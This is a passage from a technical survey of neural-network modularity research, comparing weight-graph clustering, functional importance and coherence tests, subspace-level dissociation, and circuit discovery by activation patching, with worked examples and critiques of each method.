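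However, Filan and colleagues apply this procedure only when they train networks with a penalty that rewards clusterability, because gradient descent could otherwise satisfy the penalty by rescaling neurons. The fully connected networks in the main experiments keep the scales they had after training. Shuffling does not solve the problem, since it mixes weights from neurons with different scales. L1 and L2 penalties make it worse, because they favour some scales over others even when the function is the same. Part of their irregular effect on the n-cut may therefore be due to scale rather than organization.

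To build the graph for convolutional networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's output, Filan and colleagues divide the weights by the channel's standard deviation and multiply them by its learned scaling factor. This removes the arbitrary scale of the incoming weights, but the next layer's weights can still offset a change in the learned factor.

A simple check would be to normalize the networks before clustering and shuffling them. If they still clustered better than their shuffled versions, rescaling would be an unlikely explanation. The choice of normalization would still matter, because giving all neurons incoming weight vectors of the same length produces a different graph from doing so for their outgoing weight vectors.

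### Later graphs, including transformers

Other researchers have used the modularity score Q, which Béna and Goodman applied to their two-part networks. Unlike shuffling, its usual random baseline keeps each neuron's total connection strength, but it allows connections between any two neurons, even within the same layer. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that this baseline fits layered networks badly. When they searched for the division with the highest Q in small reinforcement-learning networks, the modules often covered too few layers.

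They therefore merged groups to improve two other scores, the share of connection strength that stays inside a module and the agreement between the weight-based modules and groups of neurons with correlated activations. Merging raised the first by 16.8 per cent and the second by 33.7 per cent on average. The resulting modules depend on activations as well as weights, so they agree with the activations partly because the search optimized for that agreement.

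Transformers need a different graph because attention heads have no direct weights between them and communicate only through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures whether one component writes in the directions that another reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here W is the first component's write matrix, R is the second component's read matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Multiplying R or W by a constant leaves C unchanged, so rescaling a component does not change the strength of its edges.

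If the directions were random, C² would average 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, *d* is 768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.04. At initialization, 2 to 3 per cent of head pairs lay more than two standard deviations above this baseline, and about as many lay that far below it. Across seven trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs lay more than two standard deviations above or below it. Many pairs were less aligned than expected by chance, so training also seems to keep some heads from reading what others write.

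Nearly half of the possible connections between GPT-2's heads were stronger than chance, so Wang kept only the 1,051 of 28,512 that stood out from others of the same type and distance between layers. A search for the division with the highest Q then found five groups among the model's 144 heads, which were stable across ten random starts. Every group spanned at least eight of the twelve layers, so the groups do not simply follow the order of the layers.

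One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, which help the model repeat a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Disabling the group removed 94.7 per cent of this copying ability, while disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9 per cent. At least for copying, then, grouping heads by their weights identified a set that the model uses.

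These results do not directly extend those of Filan and colleagues to transformers, because the random baseline tests individual connections, whereas shuffling the weights tests how well the whole graph divides. Stable groups can also occur in a graph that is no more clusterable than versions of it with shuffled weights. Wang notes that the map shows which components could communicate, not which ones do on a given input.

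*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that modular structure also emerged during training in the weights of a language model, but that model has its own architecture, so the result is not evidence about standard transformers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) studies transformers and finds between 6 and 87 groups per layer, but it links units whose activations are correlated on 1,000 samples of text. The groups therefore depend on the chosen text, and two units can be correlated because they respond to the same input, even if no strong weights connect them.

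## Whether clusters of neurons have distinct functions

A group of strongly connected neurons need not have a distinct function, as Béna and Goodman showed with their two-part networks. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests one reason why. Information travels along chains of connections, and structural modules lead to functional ones only if these chains also stay within the module boundaries.

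### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters of neurons have distinct functions. Confirming this directly would require a person to study every cluster, so they used two indirect measures that a program can calculate. Both are based on an ideal in which each subtask has its own cluster.

Importance is the accuracy that the network loses when an experimenter removes a group. If no other group can perform a necessary subtask, removing the one that does should cause damage. Coherence is the degree to which the neurons in a group respond to a common feature of the input, as they should if they work on the same subtask. Hod and colleagues measured coherence in three ways:

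- Class range is the largest loss of accuracy on any class after the group's removal, minus the smallest. It is high if, for example, the network can no longer recognize sevens but still recognizes the other digits.
- The visualization score comes from an artificial image that a program adjusts to maximize the total absolute activation of the group's neurons. A high score means that one image can strongly affect many of them at once.
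- Output entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes when it receives that image. Low entropy means that the image points to a particular class.

### Comparing each group with random groups

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a graph of the network. Its edges are either the sizes of the weights or the squared correlations between the neurons' activations.
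2. Divide the graph by spectral clustering, for the whole network at once or layer by layer. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.
3. Split any cluster that spans several layers into one group per layer, because different layers represent different kinds of features.
4. For each group, draw 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.
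5. Rank the real group among the 20 and convert its rank to a percentile, *p*. The top rank gives 0.025 and the bottom rank gives 0.975.

The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of a network's *n* groups:

F = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i.

If the real groups were no different from random ones, F would average 0.98. A higher value means that unusually many groups rank near the top. The effect measure describes the typical group instead. If *x* is a group's score and μ is the average score of its random controls, it is the average over all groups of

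2x / (x + μ).

A group that scores the same as its controls gets 1, and no group can get more than 2.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a network has ten groups, and removing a random group of the same size always costs about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Removing any of five real groups costs 4 points, and removing any of the other five costs nothing. Half the percentiles are then 0.025 and half are 0.975, so

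F = (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86,

far above 0.98. The effect measure is

(8/6 + 0)/2 = 0.67,

which is below 1. Hod and colleagues interpret such a combination as evidence that clustering has found some specialized groups, although the typical group is not specialized.

But the real groups in this example cause an average loss of 2 points, the same as the random ones. The effect measure still falls below 1 because a group that causes twice the expected loss scores only 1.33, while one that causes no loss scores 0. A low value can therefore mean that the groups vary widely in importance, even if their average importance matches that of random groups.

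### Important groups

The table gives the results for importance. The first number in each cell is the Fisher statistic and the second is the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
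| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

The Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of the 20 cases. The effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five, four of them in VGG-16. Clustering therefore produced highly important groups more often than random selection would, but it also produced many groups whose removal had little effect. Results for the CIFAR-10 network were broadly similar when the number of clusters varied between 8 and 16.

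Such a spread in damage could arise even if the clusters had no distinct functions. If clustering tends to put neurons with large weights in some groups and neurons with small weights in others, removing a large-weight group will do much more damage than removing a small-weight one. Random groups would contain both kinds of neuron, so removing them would do an intermediate amount of damage. Matching the random groups for total connection strength, as well as for size and layer, would test this explanation.

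### Coherent groups that do not match classes

The next table gives the visualization scores in the same format.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
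| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

Fifteen of these 20 Fisher statistics were significant, but none of those for the small convolutional network were. The measures based on classes were significant much less often. Class range was significant in only two of 20 cases, and its effect measure was below 1 in all of them. Output entropy was significant in at most four.

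In VGG-16, removing a cluster of neurons did more damage overall than removing a random group, but the damage varied less between classes. One would expect this if the clusters detect edges, textures or other features that many classes share. Csordás and colleagues found class-specific weights in image classifiers. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues trained their masks to separate the classes, and the weights they found need not make up whole clusters.

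Hod and colleagues give an example of neurons grouped by a feature unrelated to class. They trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, then made a picture of each first-layer group from the correlations between its neurons and the pixels. Almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups were less selective. Low n-cuts in similar networks had only suggested this separation. The pictures cover only the first layer, and later layers must combine the two digits.

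The visualization score is a less direct measure of coherence than these pictures. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), networks process optimized images differently from natural ones, so neurons that respond together to an optimized image may not respond together to photographs. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights also changes the score, and can change the n-cut, without changing what the network computes. A group may therefore score highly because its neurons have large incoming weights.

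### Groups of near-copies

Redundancy could also produce groups that are both coherent and important. Suppose a layer contains five copies of an edge detector. Clustering will probably put them together, and a single image will excite them all. Removing all five eliminates the edge signal, while removing a random group of the same size usually leaves some copies. The group does have a common function, but only because it repeats what a single neuron does.

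Hod and colleagues give two arguments that redundancy doesn't explain all their results. The first is that clustering by activations should detect duplicate neurons more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably produce more important or coherent groups. The claim about importance holds, but in the CIFAR-10 network the groups based on activations were much more coherent. That network was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy.

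Their second argument is that networks trained without dropout or weight penalties often had higher scores. But they report the same figures for these networks in the removal tests and the visualization tests, so at least one set must have been copied by mistake.

### Grouping neurons by their inputs or their outputs

Lange and colleagues found more direct evidence of redundancy. They trained 270 small digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, under 30 settings of dropout and weight penalties. They kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy and grouped the neurons in each layer by how similarly they function.

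Similar function can mean two things. Two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one might raise the score for 8 and the other the score for 9. They are similar in what drives them (upstream) and different in what they affect (downstream). Lange and colleagues used two measures of each kind:

- Covariance (upstream) measures whether two neurons' activations vary together across images.
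- Input sensitivity (upstream) measures whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) measures whether small changes to the two neurons affect the same outputs.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) measures whether the effect of one neuron on the error depends on the other. It applies Lipson's definition of a local function to pairs of neurons.

With and without normalization, this gives eight measures. All of them ignore signs, so two neurons with exactly opposite behaviour count as similar.

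For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q, which Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced for networks of any kind. Let e_c be the share of all pairwise similarity that lies within group *c*, and let a_c be the share of similarity that belongs to the neurons in *c*, whichever neurons they are paired with. Then

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²).

The term a_c² is the share expected by chance, given each neuron's total similarity. For example, suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs. The total similarity is 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4, of which each pair holds 1/2.4 = 0.417. Each pair also accounts for half the total, so

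Q = 2 × (0.417 − 0.25) = 0.33.

Putting all four neurons in one group gives a Q of 0. Lange and colleagues caution that this chance baseline comes from the study of random connections and may not suit similarities between neurons.

They found that dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did and hardly changed the number of groups, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons within each group behave like near-copies. A high Q can therefore come from repetition rather than from dividing a task into parts.

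The main finding is that the upstream measures produced broadly similar groups of neurons, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups agreed little with the downstream groups. Whether two neurons belong to the same functional module therefore depends on whether "function" refers to their inputs or their outputs.

Training seems to explain only part of this pattern. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared with training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was present in untrained networks. The gap between the families also existed before training, and training narrowed it slightly. So groups of neurons with similar effects on the output may partly reflect the architecture and the random starting weights. A graph of weights doesn't show which kind of similarity matters, because it doesn't distinguish a neuron's incoming connections from its outgoing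 ones.

More recent work has found a similar split in language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly reflected the input words, while those in the last third mostly influenced the output words. Few features scored highly on both. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that input and output meanings differed for 70.7 per cent of the features where both could be described reliably. The exact share is uncertain because language models wrote and scored most of the descriptions.

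One response is to group neurons only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, by combining the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, standard clustering of the same information into 16 groups produced groups in which 14 to 20 per cent of neuron pairs had entirely opposite effects on the answer. With the harmonic mean, the share was 0.1 per cent. Most of this drop follows from the method's design, which sets the similarity of neurons with opposing effects to zero, but the comparison also shows how often standard clustering groups such neurons together.

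### From a candidate group to a function

Clustering by weights is most useful for choosing which groups of neurons to investigate. Hod and colleagues recommend their measures for this screening, but acknowledge that they do not show what subtask a group performs or how it relates to other groups.

To show that a group of neurons has a distinct function, an experimenter needs to predict which behaviour will change and which will stay the same when the group is altered. Soligo and colleagues came close to this with small navigation networks. Setting all the parameters of one module to −50 reduced up and down movements by 95 per cent. In a network for a three-dimensional environment, disabling one module reduced forward and backward movements by 83 per cent. In the environments with obstacles, the agents succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that failed did not rise, so the remaining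 modules could still make sensible decisions. These networks had been trained with a penalty on long connections to make them modular, so the results don't show that groups in ordinary networks are equally distinct.

When Han and colleagues disabled neurons they had selected for language tasks, large language models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. When they disabled neurons selected for physical reasoning, the models' sentences were well formed but their conclusions were wrong. A drop in overall accuracy would not distinguish these two kinds of damage.

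The side-by-side digits would allow a similar test of clusters found from weights alone. Activation patching would be more informative here than measuring accuracy, which would fall to chance whichever digit the network lost. Suppose the image shows 3 and 4, so the answer is 7, and one first-layer group seems to handle the left digit. Replacing that group's activations with those from an image of 8 and 4 should change the answer to 2. Replacing them with those from an image of 3 and 9 should leave it at 7, because only the right digit differs. If both replacements changed the answer, the group would carry information about both digits, however well separated it looked in the weight graph.

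## Modules that do not line up with neurons

Clustering a weight graph and masking whole neurons both treat a module as a set of neurons. But a network can also separate two computations by using a different pattern of activity for each across the same neurons.

### Two computations in two neurons

Let p and q be the results of two independent computations, which a network stores in two neurons as

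h₁ = (p − q)/√2

h₂ = (p + q)/√2.

If p is 3 and q is 1, the activations h₁ and h₂ are 1.41 and 2.83. Both neurons respond to both computations, but the next layer can recover each result exactly, because p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The axes for p and q lie at 45 degrees to the axes for the neurons.

Silencing the first neuron makes both values wrong, because the next layer then recovers 2 for p and 2 for q. An experimenter could instead remove the direction (1, 1), along which p varies. The activations become −0.71 and 0.71, from which the next layer recovers 0 for p and the correct value, 1, for q. Removing the direction (−1, 1) sets q to 0 and leaves p unchanged. There is therefore a double dissociation between the two directions, but not between the two neurons.

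In a larger network, a computation may need several directions. Together, all the activity patterns that those directions can produce form a subspace.

### Unit, orthogonal and linear modularity

Saha and colleagues turn this idea into three definitions. Let h be the list of a layer's D activations on some input, and let Q be a D-by-D matrix that re-describes them along new axes:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

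The block z_A should carry function A, z_B should carry function B, and z_res holds everything else. To remove function A, the experimenter sets z_A to zero and converts the result back into activations with Q⁻¹. The definitions differ in which matrices they allow:

- Unit modularity allows Q only to reorder the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
- Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation, QᵀQ = I. The functions may share neurons, but their subspaces must be at right angles.
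- Linear modularity allows any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the most that Q stretches any direction, divided by the least. The subspaces may then meet at other angles.

Each definition includes the one before it, so a network with unit modularity also has the other two kinds.

Some cases need the loosest definition, such as h₁ = p + 0.6q and h₂ = 0.8q. The directions for p and q are 53 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis, but an invertible matrix can, because q = 1.25h₂ and p = h₁ − 0.75h₂. With the best choice of scale, this matrix has a condition number of 2. For two directions 10 degrees apart, the condition number is about 11, and it grows without limit as the angle shrinks. Without a bound on the condition number, any two distinct directions would count as separable.

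### The double-dissociation index

To score a separation, Saha and colleagues remove each subspace from the running network and measure accuracy on both tasks. With R(i, j) again standing for the drop in accuracy on task j after the removal of part i, their index is

DDI = max(0, min[R(A, A), R(B, B)] − max[R(A, B), R(B, A)]).

It takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the worse of the two side effects.

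One experiment used ten recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time. A context signal indicated which of the two to judge. The intact networks were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. The table shows their percentage accuracy after each removal.

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
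| Everything else | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index can in principle reach 1, but guessing is right half the time here, so a network reduced to guessing loses only 0.37. The observed index is about three quarters of that. An index of 0 is harder to interpret, because the removals may have done nothing or damaged both tasks equally.

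### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

The main experiment follows a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, who trained each recurrent network on 20 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 such tasks, with a separate input to specify each task, and compared two tasks that have little in common. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

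The networks used either softplus neurons, whose output ln(1 + eˣ) is always positive, or tanh neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Both versions exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task.

Yang and colleagues had measured specialization by comparing how much a neuron's activity varies across the stimuli of each task:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

A value near 1 or −1 means that the neuron responds mainly during one task. Saha and colleagues counted neurons with values beyond ±0.5 as specialized. They found that 74 per cent of softplus neurons met this threshold, compared with only 30 per cent of tanh neurons. Yang and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast. The table gives the double-dissociation index at each level.

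| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by specialization | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of the tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08, so a poor ranking does not fully explain the failure at the neuron level. The separation at the other two levels is real but incomplete. A random direction would count as correct about 20 per cent of the time in these tasks, so a network reduced to guessing on the target task, with no side effects, would have an index of nearly 0.8.

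The softplus column also shows that the search can miss the best answer. Every rotation is a permitted linear map, so the best linear score cannot be lower than the best orthogonal one, yet the search found 0.70 for linear maps and 0.73 for orthogonal ones. A low index may therefore result from a failed search.

Lange and colleagues justified grouping individual neurons partly by citing a result that independent subspaces can often be found by clustering single dimensions. The tanh networks are an exception, at least when the dimensions are the neurons. The two-neuron example is another, since no grouping of its neurons works.

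### Why positive neurons line up with tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had already proposed in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that tanh networks contain clusters that are "not aligned to unit axes". They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks and looked for dynamical motifs, patterns of activity over time that carry out a particular computation. One motif, which several tasks share, is a ring of stable states that holds a remembered direction. In softplus networks, clusters of neurons implement the motifs, and silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks that require a delayed response.

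They argue that a network benefits from placing motifs that might interfere with each other in orthogonal subspaces. If activity can only be positive and training penalizes large activations, the easiest way to do this is to give each motif its own neurons. Two activity patterns are exactly orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. When no entry is negative, every product must be zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns. Tanh neurons can take negative values, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (−1, 1) can be orthogonal while using the same neurons.

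Driscoll and colleagues based their claim about tanh networks on correlations, which showed that the same task periods resembled each other in tanh and softplus networks. Saha and colleagues added causal evidence with their removal experiments. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, also count orthogonal subspaces as implicit modules.

Geometry alone is weaker evidence of separate modules. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while a sequential task used a nearly orthogonal one. This suggests that the sequential task is separable, but confirming it would require removing each subspace and measuring the loss in performance.

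### Whether the extra freedom creates the separation

A larger family of transformations makes it easier to find a separation, just as a mask with more switches makes it easier to build a subnetwork. For 256 neurons, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers and an invertible matrix has 65,536. The rise from 0.00 to 0.47 could therefore come from a more powerful search.

The test is stricter than checking that a masked network performs its task. Saha and colleagues trained each map so that a linear readout could perform task A from z_A and task B from z_B, then removed the subspaces from the full network on 500 new trials per task. Good readouts do not guarantee selective damage. However, the choice of map favoured dissociation, because during training they kept the version that scored best on an estimate of selective damage. The tanh result of 0.47 is also the highest across all the subspace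 sizes and condition-number limits they tried, so it probably overstates what a typical search would find.

They also ran the search on two pairs of tasks that need a common computation. One paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the two stimuli, and the other paired DM1 with a task that requires making the same comparison while ignoring irrelevant stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The flexible search therefore does not separate every pair of tasks, and the failures fit Driscoll and colleagues' finding that related tasks reuse the same motifs.

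These pairs are also evidence against the possibility that the main result only reflects each task having its own input signal. Removing the directions that carry the signal for Anti might disable Anti without affecting its computation. But if that explained the result, the search should also have been able to dissociate DM1 from its delayed version, since they have separate signals too, and it could not.

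Saha and colleagues ran two further controls on only the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretch activity by the same amounts but in random directions. They also trained maps on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for random maps and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Flexibility alone evidently cannot produce the dissociation, which depends on finding particular directions.

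The content of those directions is less clear. Motion and colour reach the network through separate inputs, so removing the motion evidence would impair motion judgments even if one shared mechanism made both decisions. Removing everything else lowered performance by about 15 points on each task, which suggests that the two tasks depend partly on shared activity. A stronger test of separate mechanisms would leave the evidence intact and disrupt only the later steps that turn it into a decision.

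### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For pre-trained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues judged the subspaces by retrieval and did not remove them while the model performed a task. Their test images show each of 100 photographs in the same 100 artistic styles. If the subspaces work, an image's nearest neighbors should share its style in the style subspace and its content in the content subspace.

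The style ratio is the share of the 99 nearest images that match in style when the search uses the style subspace, divided by the share that match in style when it uses the content subspace. The content ratio is defined the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results below are for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

| Transformation allowed | Style ratio | Content ratio |
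|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same order, but in ResNets the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with invertible maps.

For language, Saha and colleagues compared sentences with the same grammatical structure and sentences with the same meaning. The score is the share of one subspace's retrieval accuracy that the other subspace lacks. In GPT-2 XL, when only the nearest sentence was considered, reordering neurons scored 0 for both grammar and meaning. Rotations scored 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and invertible maps scored 0.95 and 0.79. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words, so the separation of meaning is not very surprising. The grammar result is more striking because sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

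Retrieval shows that a subspace contains information, but not that the model uses it. For example, in the motion and colour networks, a single direction explained 77 per cent of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace to test whether a model loses the ability to recognize objects but can still judge textures.

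The advantage of invertible maps over rotations is also hard to interpret in these tests, because an invertible map can stretch the directions that distinguish styles. Stretching brings images of the same style relatively closer together without further separating style from content. It has no such effect in a removal test, since setting a coordinate to zero deletes the same information whether or not the coordinate was stretched. Most of the maps had fairly low condition numbers by comparison, but some reached around 10,000, enough to separate two directions about a hundredth of a degree apart.

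When Saha and colleagues trained the maps on shuffled content and style labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed to separate the content of handwritten digits from their class, as it should, since the content determines the class. These controls show that the subspaces reflect real properties of the images, but not that the model processes those properties separately. Running the same search on untrained vision models, as Cao and colleagues did with masks on BERT, would at least test whether training produced the separation.

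### What this means for masks and weight graphs

Masks and weight graphs describe a network in one basis, the axes given by its neurons. The two-neuron example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the next layer doubles p and triples q, and stores the results in two neurons in the same rotated form. The weights between the layers are then

| | From h₁ | From h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To first neuron | 2.5 | −0.5 |
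| To second neuron | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The two computations are independent, but no binary mask can isolate the one for p. To ignore q, a neuron in the second layer would need equal weights from h₁ and h₂, and a mask can make them equal only by deleting both.

Clustering the weight graph gives a wrong answer here. The graph has strong links of 2.5 and weak links of 0.5, so clustering would divide it neatly into two groups, with an n-cut of 0.33. Each group contains one neuron from each layer, but both groups carry p and q equally.

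Negative results from these methods therefore apply only to the neurons and weights that researchers searched. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights their LSTM used for either addition or multiplication, both operations failed. This is good evidence that the operations shared weights, but they could still have occupied separate subspaces. A positive result is more general, because functions that use separate neurons also satisfy the two looser definitions.

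Some measures avoid the problem. For example, Wang's map of a transformer compares the directions that one component writes to the residual stream with those that another reads from it, so rotating the stream's axes does not change any of the map's values.

The neurons are still not an arbitrary choice of axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If a tanh neuron receives the sum of p and q, raising q from 0 to 0.5 increases its output by 0.46 when p is 0, but by only 0.02 when p is 2. Two computations in separate subspaces can therefore interfere when they run at the same time through the same neurons. Anti and DM1 never run at the same time, so their dissociation shows that an experimenter can remove either one, but it doesn't show that the network could carry out both at once.

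## Pruned subnetworks compared with circuits found by intervention

Removing a subspace changes a network's activations but not its weights. Most researchers who look for the parts behind a language model's behaviour also intervene on activations, and they call the parts they find a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. In language models, the nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that takes its output as input.

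A circuit and a trained mask can both be presented as "the part that does the task", but the methods used to find them test the network for different properties.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value on another input and measures how the output changes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a task in which GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a two-digit number above 17. The corrupted prompt replaces 1517 with 1501, so almost any ending is valid. To test one attention head, an experimenter would

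1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output,
2. run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one, and
3. compare the probability of the endings 18 to 99 with the probability of 00 to 17.

If the valid endings lead by 0.84 in the normal run and by 0.50 after the replacement, the head must carry information about the starting year that affects the answer. If the lead stays at 0.84, the head may be irrelevant, or its output may be the same on both prompts. The test would miss a head that only detects that the sentence needs a number, because both sentences need one. The resulting circuit therefore explains why the model treats the two prompts differently, but it doesn't include everything the model needs to complete the sentence.

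Overwriting a normal activation with a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the information there. Patching can also test whether the information in an activation from another input is enough to change the answer. Cirillo and colleagues gave a sound classifier a recording of rain and replaced the output of one feed-forward layer with that layer's output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three layers changed the answer, and patching the first raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753.

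Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output and patches one edge at a time. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and D a measure of how far their predictions differ, ACDC removes an edge for good when

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. On the year task, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

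### Three differences between the searches

| | Trained weight mask | Circuit search by patching |
|---|---|---|
| What the search removes | Single weights | Components or the edges between them |
| What replaces it | Zero | Usually the activation from a corrupted prompt |
| What counts as success | Accuracy on the task | Usually agreement with the full model |

These are the typical choices, though several methods mix them. An edge search can disconnect an attention head from one later component while leaving it connected to another, but it cannot separate two functions that use different weights inside the head.

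The measure of success matters because a circuit can be accurate without behaving like the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / C(y) ),

where P(y) is the probability that the full model gives to the word *y* and C(y) is the probability that the circuit gives to it. A value of 0 means that the predictions are identical.

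Suppose the full model gives "John" a probability of 0.6, "Mary" 0.1 and one other word 0.3, and John is correct. A circuit that gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 also picks John, so its accuracy is the same. But its divergence from the model is 0.96, because it gives "John" a much higher probability. Conmy and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the indirect object task, where the model must work out who receives an object. When the search rewarded only the preference for the right name, the circuit's gap in log-probability between the two names could exceed 15, compared with about 4 in the full model.

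Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer to judge a circuit by its accuracy. They argue that comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. Accuracy is a reasonable measure if the aim is to find a part of the model that can do the task. But if the aim is to learn how the full model does it, a circuit whose probabilities are very different from the full model's is a poor guide, even when its top answer is right.

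### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

An experimenter can replace an activation with zero, with its mean over a dataset, or with its value on a corrupted prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing a component's output has the same effect as deleting the component. Replacing the output with its mean has the same effect as replacing it with a fixed constant. Both methods leave a smaller model that can run alone. A corrupted activation changes with every prompt, so the full model has to process the corrupted prompt as well.

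The main objection to zeroing a component's output is that it can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Suppose a neuron receives *x* + 10 from component A, where *x* lies between 1 and 3 and carries the information for the task. Component B always contributes −10, so the neuron's total is *x*. Zeroing B raises the total to between 11 and 13, outside the range that later layers normally receive. The network may then fail even though B carries no information about the prompt. Replacing B's output with its mean or its corrupted value, both −10, changes nothing.

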